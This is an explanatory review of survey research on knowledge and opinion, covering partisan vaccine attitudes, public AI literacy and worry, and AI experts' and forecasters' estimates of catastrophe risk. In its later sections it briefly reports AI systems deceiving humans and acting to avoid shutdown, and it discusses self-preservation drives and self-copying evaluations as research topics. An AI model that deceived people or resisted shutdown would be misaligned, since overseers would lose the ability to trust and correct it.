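All of the change was among Republicans. It began with a pandemic in which people argued daily about compulsory vaccination, so some of it may reflect a principle about what governments can demand. A person can believe that a vaccine is safe and still object to a rule that requires it. In both 2019 and 2023, Pew found that 88% of Americans thought the benefits of the MMR vaccine outweighed its risks.

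But the parties have also moved apart on the vaccines themselves. In 2019 a Gallup poll found that 67% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans thought it was extremely important for parents to have their children vaccinated. In 2024 the figures were 63% and 26%. By then, 31% of Republicans thought vaccines were more dangerous than the diseases they prevent, compared with 5% of Democrats.

Opinion on COVID-19 vaccines changed even faster. Pew asked people whether they would definitely or probably get one:

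| | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | 79% | 65% | 14 points |
| September 2020 | 58% | 44% | 14 points |
| November 2020 | 69% | 50% | 19 points |
| February 2021 (including people already vaccinated) | 83% | 56% | 27 points |

Willingness to be vaccinated fell by 21 points in both parties over the summer of 2020, when many people feared that the Trump administration would rush a vaccine out before the election. It was not yet obvious which party would end up more sceptical. Maguire, Persson and colleagues ran an experiment that October, reported in *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning* (2022), and predicted that Democrats, rather than Republicans, would welcome evidence of side effects. They pointed out that Kamala Harris, then the Democratic vice-presidential candidate, had said she would be wary of a vaccine promoted by Trump.

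In November, the first large trials showed that the vaccines worked very well, and Joe Biden won the election. By February, willingness to get vaccinated had risen by 25 points among Democrats and 12 among Republicans. The rise in both parties suggests that the trial results persuaded some people regardless of politics. But both parties could read about the same trials, so the difference between them probably had more to do with who was now in charge of the vaccines, what each party's leaders and news sources were saying, and how dangerous people thought the virus was.

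### Reading the same COVID-19 data

The autumn of 2020 should have been a good time to test whether party loyalty distorts how people read evidence. Using smartphone location data, Maguire and colleagues report that partisanship was a better predictor of whether Americans kept their distance from others than the number of local COVID-19 cases or deaths.

They gave Americans the skin cream problem that Kahan had used and a second table based on the same figures. The second table was about lockdowns, masks, vaccine side effects, a symptom of COVID-19 or the drug hydroxychloroquine, which Trump had promoted. As before, each table had two versions with opposite correct answers.

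Among the 1,114 Democrats and Republicans whose answers were compared, party made no detectable difference on any topic. On the four political topics combined, people were about as likely to be right when the correct answer suited their party as when it didn't. More numerate people were no more biased than others.

Each political topic had only about 220 people, divided between two parties and two versions, so the experiment could easily have missed a bias on any one topic. The combined result from 880 people is stronger. Its margin of error is about seven points, so the experiment would probably have detected a bias as large as the 9.3 points that Stagnaro and colleagues found on other subjects. However, the researchers excluded nearly a third of the people they had recruited, mostly for failing attention checks, and careless readers might rely on party the most.

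People's existing beliefs strongly affected how they read the table, even though it was about coughs, a subject on which neither party had a position. When the table showed that a dry cough was more common with COVID-19 than with flu, 84% of people read it correctly, but when the same numbers showed the opposite, 91% got it wrong.

Maguire and colleagues conclude that the parties disagreed about COVID-19 because people failed to reason, not because they reasoned to protect their group. Their results do show that many people answered from expectation without working through the numbers. But on the political topics, those expectations could still have come from the person's party. Maguire and colleagues cite earlier work by Pennycook and others that strongly linked scepticism about COVID-19 to the news outlets people preferred. Two people who read a table equally well can still disagree if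 they have followed different news for six months.

This would also explain how opinion on vaccines could change so quickly. Republican support for school vaccine requirements fell by 22 points between 2019 and 2023. Republicans did not lose their textbook knowledge of biology in those years, so a lack of knowledge can't explain the fall. Knowledge still mattered, since Light and colleagues found that opponents of COVID-19 vaccines knew less than supporters, but so did party, where the difference had been small a few years earlier. A survey that finds an issue free of party politics, like Fernbach's on GM food in 2017, therefore describes the issue only at that time.

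Even the hepatitis B vaccine, which Kahan used as an example of a vaccine nobody fought over, has since become contested. In June 2025 Robert F. Kennedy Jr., Trump's health secretary and a long-standing critic of vaccines, dismissed every member of the committee that advises the government on vaccination. That December, their replacements voted to stop recommending a dose at birth for babies whose mothers test negative for the virus.

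## What members of the public who know more about AI believe, 2018 to 2026

In some surveys of the public, people who know more about AI are more worried, in others they are less worried, and in others knowledge makes no difference. Safety advocates and AI developers can therefore both find surveys that seem to support them. Much of the variation between surveys comes from differences in what pollsters count as knowledge, and some comes from differences in what they count as worry.

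### Four measures that polls call knowledge

Pollsters may record whether people have heard of AI or of a particular risk, how often they use AI, how much they say they know, or how well they do on a quiz.

It is hard to measure whether people have heard of a risk. The Existential Risk Observatory, which has surveyed awareness of extinction risk from AI since December 2022, asks people to list the three events most likely to cause human extinction within a century. It counts them as aware if they mention AI, robots or computers. People therefore count as unaware if they have read the arguments about AI but think nuclear war, a pandemic and an asteroid are more likely to cause extinction. Because the measure captures agreement that AI is a leading risk as well as awareness, it is bound to be linked to concern.

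Comparing people by how much they use AI has a similar problem, because people who like AI have more reason to use it. Civiqs' *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025), based on polling of more than 10,000 Americans, reports that the most frequent users think very highly of AI, although two thirds of Americans do not trust it to be safe. This doesn't show that using AI reassures anyone. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also makes this comparison.

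Researchers sometimes give self-assessed knowledge a more impressive name. *Women Worry, Men Adopt?* (2026) uses "digital literacy" to mean how well people say they understand AI and could explain it. In *Study Report*, written for the website Clearer Thinking, Travis M. asked 403 Americans in October 2025 how much they knew about AI and how concerned they were about 16 possible problems, including job losses, superintelligence and giving up control to AI. The correlation between self-assessed knowledge and average concern was −0.06, which could be chance. The true figure could plausibly be between about −0.16 and 0.04, so a strong link in either direction is unlikely. Only ten participants called themselves experts, too few to show whether experts differ.

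Quizzes don't rely on people to rate their own knowledge, but people who score well also tend to have more education. *Objective Measurement of AI Literacy* (2025) reports that people with a degree scored about half a standard deviation higher on a new AI test than people without one. Comparing high and low scorers therefore partly means comparing graduates with non-graduates.

### Why people who know less may be keener to use AI

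In *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (2025), Tully, Longoni and Appel report that 64% of 301 online participants expected people who know more about AI to want to use it more, while 17% expected the opposite. All 36 executives they surveyed at a European insurance company said they would aim new AI products at customers who knew more about AI.

Tully and colleagues then tested the prediction with two multiple-choice quizzes. One had 25 questions on where companies use AI, how it works, how to use it well and what the law requires. The other had 17 questions, which the chatbots Claude and ChatGPT wrote to cover 17 skills that earlier researchers had identified as the core of AI literacy. A negative correlation in the table means that people with higher scores were less keen on AI. The correlations were calculated from the published statistics.

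| People surveyed | What counted as being keen on AI | Correlation with quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| 234 undergraduates | Willingness to use a chatbot for writing assignments | −0.23 |
| 401 online workers | Use of AI tools over the past six months | −0.28 |
| 1,006 US adults, chosen to resemble the population | Preferring AI to a human for five tasks | −0.32 |
| 1,000 online participants | General openness to AI products | −0.07 |
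| 1,099 online workers | Preferring AI to a human for 26 tasks | −0.19 |

The link runs in the same direction across these studies, but its strength varies a lot. Quiz scores account for about 10% of the variation in the sample of US adults and about 0.5% in the study of general openness. Among the 401 online workers, the link remained after Tully and colleagues controlled for gender, general knowledge, desire for autonomy and interest in new technology.

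People who know less about AI may be keener on it because it seems magical to them. Someone might assume that a program needs a sense of humour to predict whether a joke is funny, and feel awe when it succeeds. Someone who knows that the program matches patterns in data will probably be less impressed. People with lower scores for AI knowledge agreed more with statements such as "Artificial intelligence seems like wizardry", but in the sample of US adults this sense of magic accounted for only about a tenth to a third of the link between scores and keenness.

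A further experiment with 1,006 people supports the explanation better. Some people considered tasks that seem to need human traits such as emotion or humour, and again those with lower scores were keener on AI. Others considered tasks that seem to need only abilities that computers share, such as logic, and among them people with higher scores were keener. So low scorers do not like AI more for every kind of task.

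Careless answering could produce some of the same pattern. People who click through a survey without reading it do badly on a quiz and tend to end up near the middle of any opinion scale. If attentive people mostly want a human for jokes and AI for sums, careless people will seem unusually keen on AI for jokes and unusually wary of it for sums. Carelessness can't easily explain everything, because Tully and colleagues screened out some inattentive people, and their result for undergraduates held after they excluded the 42% who failed an attention check. The same problem affects most surveys that compare high and low scorers.

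### People can be keen on AI and afraid of it

In a survey of 1,000 online participants, Tully and colleagues found that people who scored lower on AI knowledge were slightly keener on AI products and also more afraid of AI. They measured fear with four statements: that AI will make people lose their humanity, turn against humans, make humans obsolete and stop people connecting with each other. Someone with 15 correct answers out of 17 was on average about 0.45 points less afraid, on a scale from 1 to 7, than someone with 10.

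People can reasonably use a technology they fear, since they would lose a useful tool by giving up a chatbot and would not make superintelligence any less likely. Kahan made a similar point about individuals and the climate. People also distinguish between danger to themselves and danger to everyone. In the Clearer Thinking survey, 43% of participants were more concerned about AI's effects on society than on their own lives, while 2.4% were more concerned about their own lives.

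Openness to AI products is an imperfect measure of willingness. One of the four statements Tully and colleagues used to measure openness was that AI products will "profoundly change my daily life" within three to five years. People could agree strongly with that statement whether they dread the change or look forward to it.

On fear, this study supports the developers' version of the deficit model, in which knowledge calms people, but the correlation is weak (about −0.11). Only one of the four statements was about AI turning against humans, and Tully and colleagues combined it with the other three, so their result provides little evidence about loss of control in particular.

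### Quiz scores and the risk of extinction

Few researchers have compared scores on an AI quiz with concern about loss of control or extinction. In *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025) reviewed 251 publications on public attitudes and found that artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly the full range of human abilities) was "almost absent" from the surveys and experiments. Some pollsters had asked about extreme outcomes. Zhang and Dafoe, for example, reported in 2019 that 12% of Americans feared a catastrophe from advanced AI. But *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which reports a survey at a Harvard book talk, still notes that little work compares people with different levels of familiarity with the subject.

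The most direct evidence is Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a poll of 2,000 US adults published by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against developing superintelligence. Participants said which of 16 things AI could already do. About 24% got at least 12 right, 61% got 8 to 11 right and 15% got 7 or fewer. They then read a description of "superhuman AI", which would far exceed the best humans at almost all mental work, and judged possible reasons for and against building it.

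| | High scorers | Middle scorers | Low scorers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible human extinction is a good reason not to build superhuman AI | 79% | 65% | 48% |
| AI becoming impossible to control is a good reason not to build it | 77% | 66% | 52% |
| Solving major scientific problems is a good reason to build it | 69% | 67% | 59% |
| Ending disease, ageing and death is a good reason to build it | 55% | 60% | 55% |

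High scorers were more likely than low scorers to accept most of the reasons on both sides, which suggests that some low scorers had no firm opinion or were not paying attention. Low scorers' second most popular policy was an immediate pause in AI development, yet 39% of them also supported unrestricted development. But inattention can't easily explain why the gap between high and low scorers was so much wider for risks than for benefits. The gap averaged about 25 points across the survey's six risks and 8 points across its six benefits.

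Confusing wording may have added to the difference. The answers about risks ran from "very good reason not to develop" to "very bad", and more than a fifth of the sample called each risk a bad reason. Some of these people may have meant that extinction would be bad. A separate question about likelihood avoids this problem and shows the same pattern. About 67% of high scorers thought advanced AI was very likely to cause significant harm to humanity if companies developed it without proper safeguards, compared with 30% of low scorers.

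A bigger problem is that the quiz answers might partly reflect which side people are on, as Kahan found with climate change. The quiz counted deceiving humans and acting to avoid being shut down among the things AI can already do, and fewer than half of the participants knew about either. Both are facts, but they are also central to the argument that people could lose control of AI, so someone already worried about AI is more likely to have heard of them, and perhaps to guess correctly. Bryson Gillette also did not adjust for differences in age, education or party, although high scorers were older, more educated and less Republican than low scorers.

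Even so, the poll shows why it matters which kind of knowledge pollsters measure. High scorers were more worried and wanted stricter rules. People who rated their own knowledge as advanced or expert were more like the low scorers, and 46% of them supported unrestricted development, as did 39% of daily users. Most high scorers (80%) described their knowledge of AI as basic or working. If the pollsters had asked only how much people thought they knew, they would probably have concluded that knowledge makes people less cautious.

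The poll seems to contradict Tully and colleagues, who found less fear among high scorers, possibly because their quizzes mostly covered how AI works and how people should use it, while the poll covered what AI can do. A chatbot could seem less mysterious to people who learn that it predicts text, but learning that AI systems have deceived people could worry them more. Shi and colleagues found a similar contrast between kinds of climate knowledge. No one seems to have tested this explanation by giving both kinds of AI quiz to the same people.

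### What Americans know about AI errors

Many Americans know that AI makes mistakes but don't know the usual word for them. In *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,519 US adults in October 2025 for the University of Wisconsin–Madison and asked about "hallucinations", the false or invented statements that AI systems sometimes produce.

| | Share of US adults |
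|---|---|
| Know that a definite answer from AI might still be wrong | 74% |
| Know that AI connected to the internet can still make things up | 68% |
| Know that a well-written prompt does not guarantee a true answer | 51% |
| Have seen AI give a wrong answer that sounded real | 53% |
| Have heard people say that AI can "hallucinate" | 47% |
| Say they know what people mean by that | 40% |

A pollster who asked only about the word would underestimate what people know. Many people who didn't answer correctly were unsure rather than mistaken. When asked whether a well-written prompt would always produce the truth, 31% neither agreed nor disagreed, and only 18% agreed.

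Knowing about these errors could make a person more or less worried about AI risk. A chatbot that invents court cases may seem too incompetent to be dangerous, or too unreliable to put in charge of anything. On another survey question, more closely related to loss of control, 42% of Americans agreed that generative AI systems "can only do what humans tell them to do", and 33% disagreed. Someone who agrees has a reason not to fear that AI will escape control. Eom and colleagues did not report whether answers to any of these questions were related to how risky people thought AI was.

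They did compare people by education, which is a poor substitute for knowledge of AI but gives a revealing result:

| | High school or less | Some college | Four-year degree or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will be very risky for society | 48% | 49% | 48% |
| AI will be very beneficial for society | 21% | 26% | 28% |
| Support industry funding of AI research | 39% | 51% | 61% |

The first two rows combine the top two answers on a five-point scale. More educated people saw more benefits in AI and were much more supportive of AI research than less educated people, but they thought AI was just as risky. Perceived risk also barely differed by party. Asking only about support for AI research might have given the impression that education makes people less worried about AI.

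The wider research is similarly mixed. Biały and colleagues cite studies from Turkey and Spain in which more educated people viewed AI more favourably, and other studies in which people who had used AI trusted it more. In a US study they describe, people who thought ChatGPT was more sentient liked AI more. This fits Tully and colleagues' explanation, since a mistaken belief about how AI works was associated with enthusiasm for it. In another US study, 88% of 264 visitors to a state fair wrongly believed that surgical robots already operate on their own, and 55% were uncomfortable with automated surgery. Biały and colleagues conclude that support for AI depends on knowledge and other factors, including trust in the institutions that use it and whether it seems to help human experts or replace them.

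### Knowledge, ideology and support for regulation

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) is the largest study to compare knowledge of AI with ideology. It surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. Its main statistical model predicts how strongly people agree that "AI requires regulation", on a scale from 1 to 7. The average answer was 5.28.

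The knowledge quiz had only three questions. People had to pick out face recognition as a use of AI, Anthropic as a company that develops it, and convincing fake videos as one of its feared consequences. About 23% got all three right. To measure ideology, Lundgren and Tallberg asked about income equality, public ownership of business and whether governments should provide for people. The model also includes age, gender, income, occupation, country, and trust in government and technology firms. The table shows the estimated difference in agreement between people who are alike in the other respects:

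| Comparison | Difference in agreement | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| All three knowledge questions right, compared with fewer | +0.26 | ±0.09 |
| Sees AI more as a risk, compared with more as an opportunity | +0.63 | ±0.15 |
| High education, compared with low | +0.66 | ±0.14 |
| Left, compared with centre | +0.09 | ±0.11 |
| Right, compared with centre | −0.04 | ±0.13 |

People who knew more about AI were clearly more supportive of regulation. The estimated difference between left and right was about half as large (0.13 points), and neither side differed reliably from the centre. In the first section's equation, b1 is positive and b2 is too small to detect. Lundgren and Tallberg did not report whether the effect of knowledge differed between left and right, so b3 is unknown. Their measure of ideology might also miss party loyalty, and pooling seven countries could obscure a division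 within one of them.

People can support regulating AI without being worried about it. The model controls for perceived risk, so the 0.26 points is the difference in support for regulation between well-informed and less informed people who see the same balance of risk and opportunity in AI. People in China were the most optimistic about AI and also the most supportive of regulating it, with an average of 5.59. An informed person may want regulation to deal with fraud or to make AI trustworthy enough to use, without fearing that people will lose control of it.

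In another part of the study, participants chose between pairs of invented proposals. Proposals aimed at people's safety were on average 12 percentage points more likely to be chosen than those aimed at innovation. People who got all three knowledge questions right preferred safety about as much as everyone else, but more strongly preferred governments to technology firms as regulators. People with high education, high income and a professional or managerial job preferred safety less than people with none of the three. So the groups most in favour of regulation in general were not the ones most inclined to put safety ahead of innovation.

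Some of the 0.26 points may also come from careless answers. About 39% of the sample failed a demanding attention check, and the main model includes them. People who click at random will probably fail the quiz, and their answers on regulation will average about 4, well below the overall average. Lundgren and Tallberg reran the main analyses of their experiment without the people who failed the check, but not the comparison of knowledge and ideology. The figure for education is also less certain than its margin of error suggests. In the UK, for example, only about 60 participants had low education, and some of them were given as much weight as 16 ordinary participants.

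### Why comparisons between countries do not isolate knowledge

People in richer countries with more AI experts tend to be less enthusiastic about AI. Tully and colleagues combined an index of AI talent, based on measures such as jobs, coursework and programming activity, with a late-2021 Ipsos poll of online adults. They measured the share of people who agreed with favourable statements, such as that AI products make life easier. Across 27 countries, each doubling of the talent score was associated with a fall of about six percentage points in this share, or about four after allowing for life expectancy, schooling and income. Each extra year of schooling was associated with a further fall of about four points.

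But the talent index mostly measures specialists. A country can have thousands of machine-learning engineers while most of its citizens know little about AI. Ipsos also surveyed only people who were online, and in poorer countries these people are often younger, richer and more educated than the rest of the population. People in different countries may also use the same scale differently. Lundgren and Tallberg noticed that Chinese participants gave higher ratings to every kind of proposal, and thought this probably reflected how they tend to answer surveys rather than stronger support.

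Countries also differ in how much people trust institutions and whether they expect new technology to make them better off. Biały and colleagues cite a comparison that found 84.5% support for AI in India, 82.7% in Singapore and 80.1% in Taiwan, but 43.4% in France. Singapore and Taiwan are rich and well educated, so wealth and schooling alone do not make a population sceptical.

Differences between countries can run opposite to differences between people within a country. In the 27-country comparison, countries with more schooling were less enthusiastic about AI, but Americans in the Wisconsin survey who had more education expected more benefits from it.

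## AI researchers and forecasters, 2022 to 2026: whether expertise brings agreement

AI researchers largely agree that AI will be important, but they disagree about whether it could end in disaster. They know much more about AI than someone who gets full marks on a public quiz about it, so if people disagreed about AI risk mainly because some of them didn't understand the technology, we would expect researchers to mostly agree about the risk.

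### What AI experts agree on

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a monthly survey of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists. It also asks the same questions of the public and of superforecasters, generalists with an unusually good record of prediction. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives results from April and May 2026. Participants judged how important AI will be by 2040, on a scale that places electricity at level 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. On average, experts gave a 70% chance of level 8 or above, and superforecasters about 66%.

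The two groups also gave similar dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the survey defined as affordable AI that beats most professionals at nearly all non-physical work. The median expert and the median superforecaster each gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, experts expect it in 2050 and superforecasters in 2047.

These averages leave out a good deal of disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, which covers the panel's first results, reports that experts differed widely about how fast AI would change society. Experts can also agree that a technology will be important without agreeing that it will be safe. The rise of humans, for example, is at the top of the scale, and it went badly for many other species.

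Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked about disaster directly in an older survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. In October 2023, they polled 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. The median researcher gave a 5% chance that AI able to outperform people at every task would have an "extremely bad" long-run effect, such as human extinction. But 42% put the chance below 5%, and 38% put it at 10% or more. Senior researchers gave much the same answers as junior ones.

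About two thirds of the researchers thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones. Nearly half of that group still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, so the researchers did not divide neatly into optimists and pessimists.

Grace and colleagues also showed some researchers a summary of an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who warns that advanced AI may give people exactly what they ask for instead of what they want. After reading it, 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 46% rated it lower. All of them had just read the same explanation, so they did not disagree simply because some hadn't heard the argument.

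Knowing how AI works may not help much with predicting its future. The same survey asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and when they would be able to do the same for every occupation. The two questions are nearly equivalent, but the combined forecasts were a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations.

### What researchers think of other people's worries

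Many AI researchers hold the developers' version of the deficit model. In the 2023 survey, 55% of those asked said that people's concerns about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research. The question didn't specify whose concerns it meant, so some respondents may have been thinking of fears inspired by films about robots rather than their colleagues' concerns.

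Researchers who had thought more about AI risk gave higher chances of an extremely bad outcome. This doesn't fit the idea that knowing the subject better reassures people, although people who find the risk plausible have more reason to think about it.

Worried researchers might also have been more willing to answer the survey. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part after reading the questions. He objected that many were written from an "AI-doomer" perspective.

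Grace replies in *FAQ* that the invitation did not mention risk and that 95% of those who answered any question reached the end. Among researchers who had given little or no thought to the social impact of smarter-than-human machines, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or something similarly bad was also 5%. This is good evidence that the 5% figure did not come from a few deeply worried researchers. It is weaker evidence about the views of the 85% of invited researchers who did not respond.

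Selection can greatly affect survey results when people choose an event for its subject. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that, before the Harvard book talk began, the median attendee gave about a 50% chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment. The median AI researcher gave 5% in response to a very similar question in 2023.

### Where experts and the public differ

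*How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) compares the answers of 1,013 AI experts and 5,410 US adults surveyed for the Pew Research Center. Each expert had written or presented work for at least one of 21 AI conferences, including some on policy and ethics. Both groups answered between August and October 2024.

| | AI experts | US adults |
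|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the US over 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 15% | 51% |
| Highly concerned about job losses | 25% | 56% |
| Highly concerned about people getting inaccurate information | 70% | 66% |
| Highly concerned about biased decisions | 55% | 55% |
| More worried that regulation will be too weak than too strict | 56% | About 60% |

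The first three rows support the developers' view that people who understand AI worry less, but the other three don't. Experts were also almost twice as likely as the public to expect fewer jobs for truck drivers (62% versus 33%), so they were not more optimistic about everything. All of these are everyday harms, and a person could be calm about them all and still fear loss of control.

About 76% of AI experts expected AI to benefit them personally, compared with 24% of US adults. The experts may well be right, since AI is their profession, but that expectation gives them a reason for enthusiasm that is separate from their knowledge of the technology.

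The 2026 forecasting panel also suggests that technical knowledge is not the only source of optimism about AI. Superforecasters were chosen for their skill at prediction, not their knowledge of AI, yet 70% of them expected AI to have a positive effect on the US over 20 years, compared with 58% of experts and 42% of the public.

It is hard to tell from Pew's figures whether expertise makes men and women disagree more about AI. Among US adults, 22% of men and 12% of women expected AI to have a positive effect, a gap of 10 points. Among experts, the figures were 63% and 36%, a gap of 27 points. With gender as the group in the first section's equation, b3 would widen the gap. But men were about 1.8 times as likely as women to be positive in both cases (22 ÷ 12 and 63 ÷ 36). So few members of the public were positive that there was less room for a large gap in percentage points.

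### Familiarity with the arguments

Expertise in AI doesn't guarantee familiarity with the arguments about loss of control. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) tested whether AI experts who know these arguments worry more. ("P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe.) Field's study is the best direct evidence that some experts are unworried because they don't understand the arguments.

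The survey had 111 participants, mostly academic researchers. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at a major machine-learning conference, and about 10% responded. Most of the AI safety researchers in the sample came from a fellowship that also supported the study.

One of the ideas in the survey was instrumental convergence, which holds that very different goals lead to the same intermediate aims, such as gaining resources. For example, an AI system told to cure a disease and one told to win at chess could both use more computing power, and neither could finish its task if someone switched it off. About 63% of participants had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard of it, and 21% said they knew it well or fairly well. (The paper's abstract mistakenly gives 21% as the share who had heard of it.)

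Some of this unfamiliarity reflects ordinary specialisation. About 41% were equally unfamiliar with Markov random fields, a type of statistical model used in machine learning. The most worried participants were slightly less familiar with machine-learning concepts, so each side had some reason to think the other lacked relevant knowledge.

Participants who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to agree that people overstate catastrophic risks from AI. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. The link looks stronger on some other questions. Of those who knew about scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the rest. But only about 25 participants knew about scalable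 oversight.

A handful of safety researchers could account for most of the correlation. They made up 9.3% of the sample, and their average agreement that the risks are overstated was about 1.45 standard deviations below everyone else's. Suppose they were also 1.5 standard deviations more familiar with instrumental convergence (an invented figure, but a plausible one for people who study the subject). Even if familiarity made no difference within either group, the correlation across the whole sample would be about

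−(0.093 × 0.907 × 1.5 × 1.45) = −0.18

That makes up most of the −0.23. Safety researchers need to know these terms for their work, and many presumably chose that work because they were already worried, so their concern could have led to their knowledge.

The average answers of each profession, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), give a better idea of what divides them:

| | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
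|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |

The last statement is the closest to instrumental convergence, and the professions disagree about it least. Many academics and engineers seem to accept the idea without knowing its name, just as many Americans know that chatbots make things up but have not heard the word "hallucination". They differ from safety researchers mainly about how near AGI is and whether people could switch it off. They might still disagree about switching it off because they have not followed the argument through, since a system with a drive for self-preservation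 may try to stop people from doing so. These comparisons are rough because the sample included no more than about ten safety researchers.

Field also ran a small experiment. Participants read one of four randomly assigned texts and then rated the same statements again. Three of the texts warned about AI or other technologies, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI. Concern rose slightly, but the change could have been due to chance. Only 87 people completed the experiment, about 22 per text, so it could have reliably detected only a large effect.

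Field suggests that participants may have been defensive, but some of their written comments were arguments. One participant understood a text but rejected it, complaining that it extrapolated naively from a trend and pointing out that the same reasoning would predict transistors too small to be physically possible.

### Forecasters who argued for eight weeks

A stricter test of the comprehension view is to make sure that each side understands the other and see whether they still disagree. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which superforecasters and experts estimated the chances of various catastrophes. Grace and colleagues give the median estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100:

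| | Median estimate |
|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% |
| Experts on nuclear and biological risks | 2% |
| AI experts | 3% |
| Experts on extinction risk in general | 4.75% |

AI experts were about eight times as worried about AI as superforecasters were, which could mean that knowing about AI increases worry. But experts on nuclear and biological risks, who don't specialize in AI, were about five times as worried as superforecasters. Perhaps studying catastrophes makes people think they are more likely, or perhaps people who already think so are drawn to the subject.

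The Forecasting Research Institute then brought 22 people together in April and May 2023 for an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree jointly investigate why. Its report, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, describes two groups of 11. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts. The concerned group were experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism community. Over eight weeks the participants read background material, wrote to each other and talked on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

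| Median chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned group | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |

In percentage points, the gap shrank by a fifth, almost entirely because the concerned group became less worried. That group still put the odds of catastrophe at about 210 times the sceptics' figure, down from about 330 times at the start. Many participants said the arguments they heard during the project were not why they changed their views. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues published the results in an academic journal in 2025 as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*.

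The organisers found that each group could summarise the other's arguments well, which is strong but not conclusive evidence against the idea that sceptics simply haven't understood. A reader who commented on the institute's summary noticed that the sceptics' description of the concerned position left out that group's first point, that avoiding extinction "requires many things to go right".

There are other reasons for caution. The organisers chose people who disagreed strongly, and such people are probably harder to persuade than most. Only 22 people took part, and they were arguing in early 2023 about AI systems far less capable than those of 2026.

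### What they still disagreed about

The two groups mostly agreed that powerful AI was likely. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant 88%, that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in over 95% of economically relevant fields. They disagreed about what would happen afterwards and how quickly. The concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics' median date was 2450.

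The two groups were much closer in their forecasts for the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how soon AI would cause harm, although these outcomes also include more than existential catastrophe.

The sceptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly, which makes extinction within a lifetime unlikely. The concerned group started from the fact that humans often wiped out the large mammals on continents they reached. Both historical patterns are reasonable starting points, and technical knowledge about AI can't settle which one applies. Similarly, Koçak and colleagues found that podcast guests' deepest disagreements were often about forecasts and about cause and effect.

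The choice of starting point also determines which side has to prove its case. Suppose five independent conditions each have a 70% chance of being met. The chance that all five are met is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. The risk of an AI catastrophe is then about 17% if causing one requires all five, but 83% if avoiding one does. Sceptics tend to think of catastrophe as the outcome that needs a long chain of events, while the concerned group thinks of survival that way.

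Readers of the institute's summary also disagreed about this. One suggested that the concerned group relied on long theoretical arguments because it was predicting a break with history and so had more to explain. Another agreed but replied that long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that failing to persuade people with good forecasting records counts against an argument. A counterargument is that a record of predicting ordinary events may not carry over to something with no precedent.

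Near-term forecasts could in principle show whose judgement to trust. The participants looked for questions that events would answer by 2030 and that would bring the two sides closer. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find AI systems able to copy themselves and avoid shutdown, but the organisers expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap. People who are worried about AI can forecast well in the short term. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a group in which three quarters gave more than a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome from advanced AI. The group's median forecasts for 2025 benchmarks of AI research ability were mostly accurate, but accurate benchmark forecasts don't show that an extinction forecast is right.

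Different prior beliefs alone could keep the two sides in disagreement, even without group loyalty. Evidence that is twice as likely if AI will cause a catastrophe as if it won't should raise the concerned group's estimate from 20% to 33%, but the sceptics' only from 0.12% to 0.24%. To reach 20%, the sceptics would need evidence about 210 times as likely if AI will cause a catastrophe as if it won't.

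### Whether research communities work as identities

Party affiliation is probably not the main group identity for people who work on AI, but a profession or an intellectual community could shape their views in the same way. According to Field, online arguments about AI have begun to turn tribal, with labels such as "doomer" and "accelerationist". Experts' opinions also differ by where they work. McClain and colleagues found that 60% of experts at universities had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of experts at companies.

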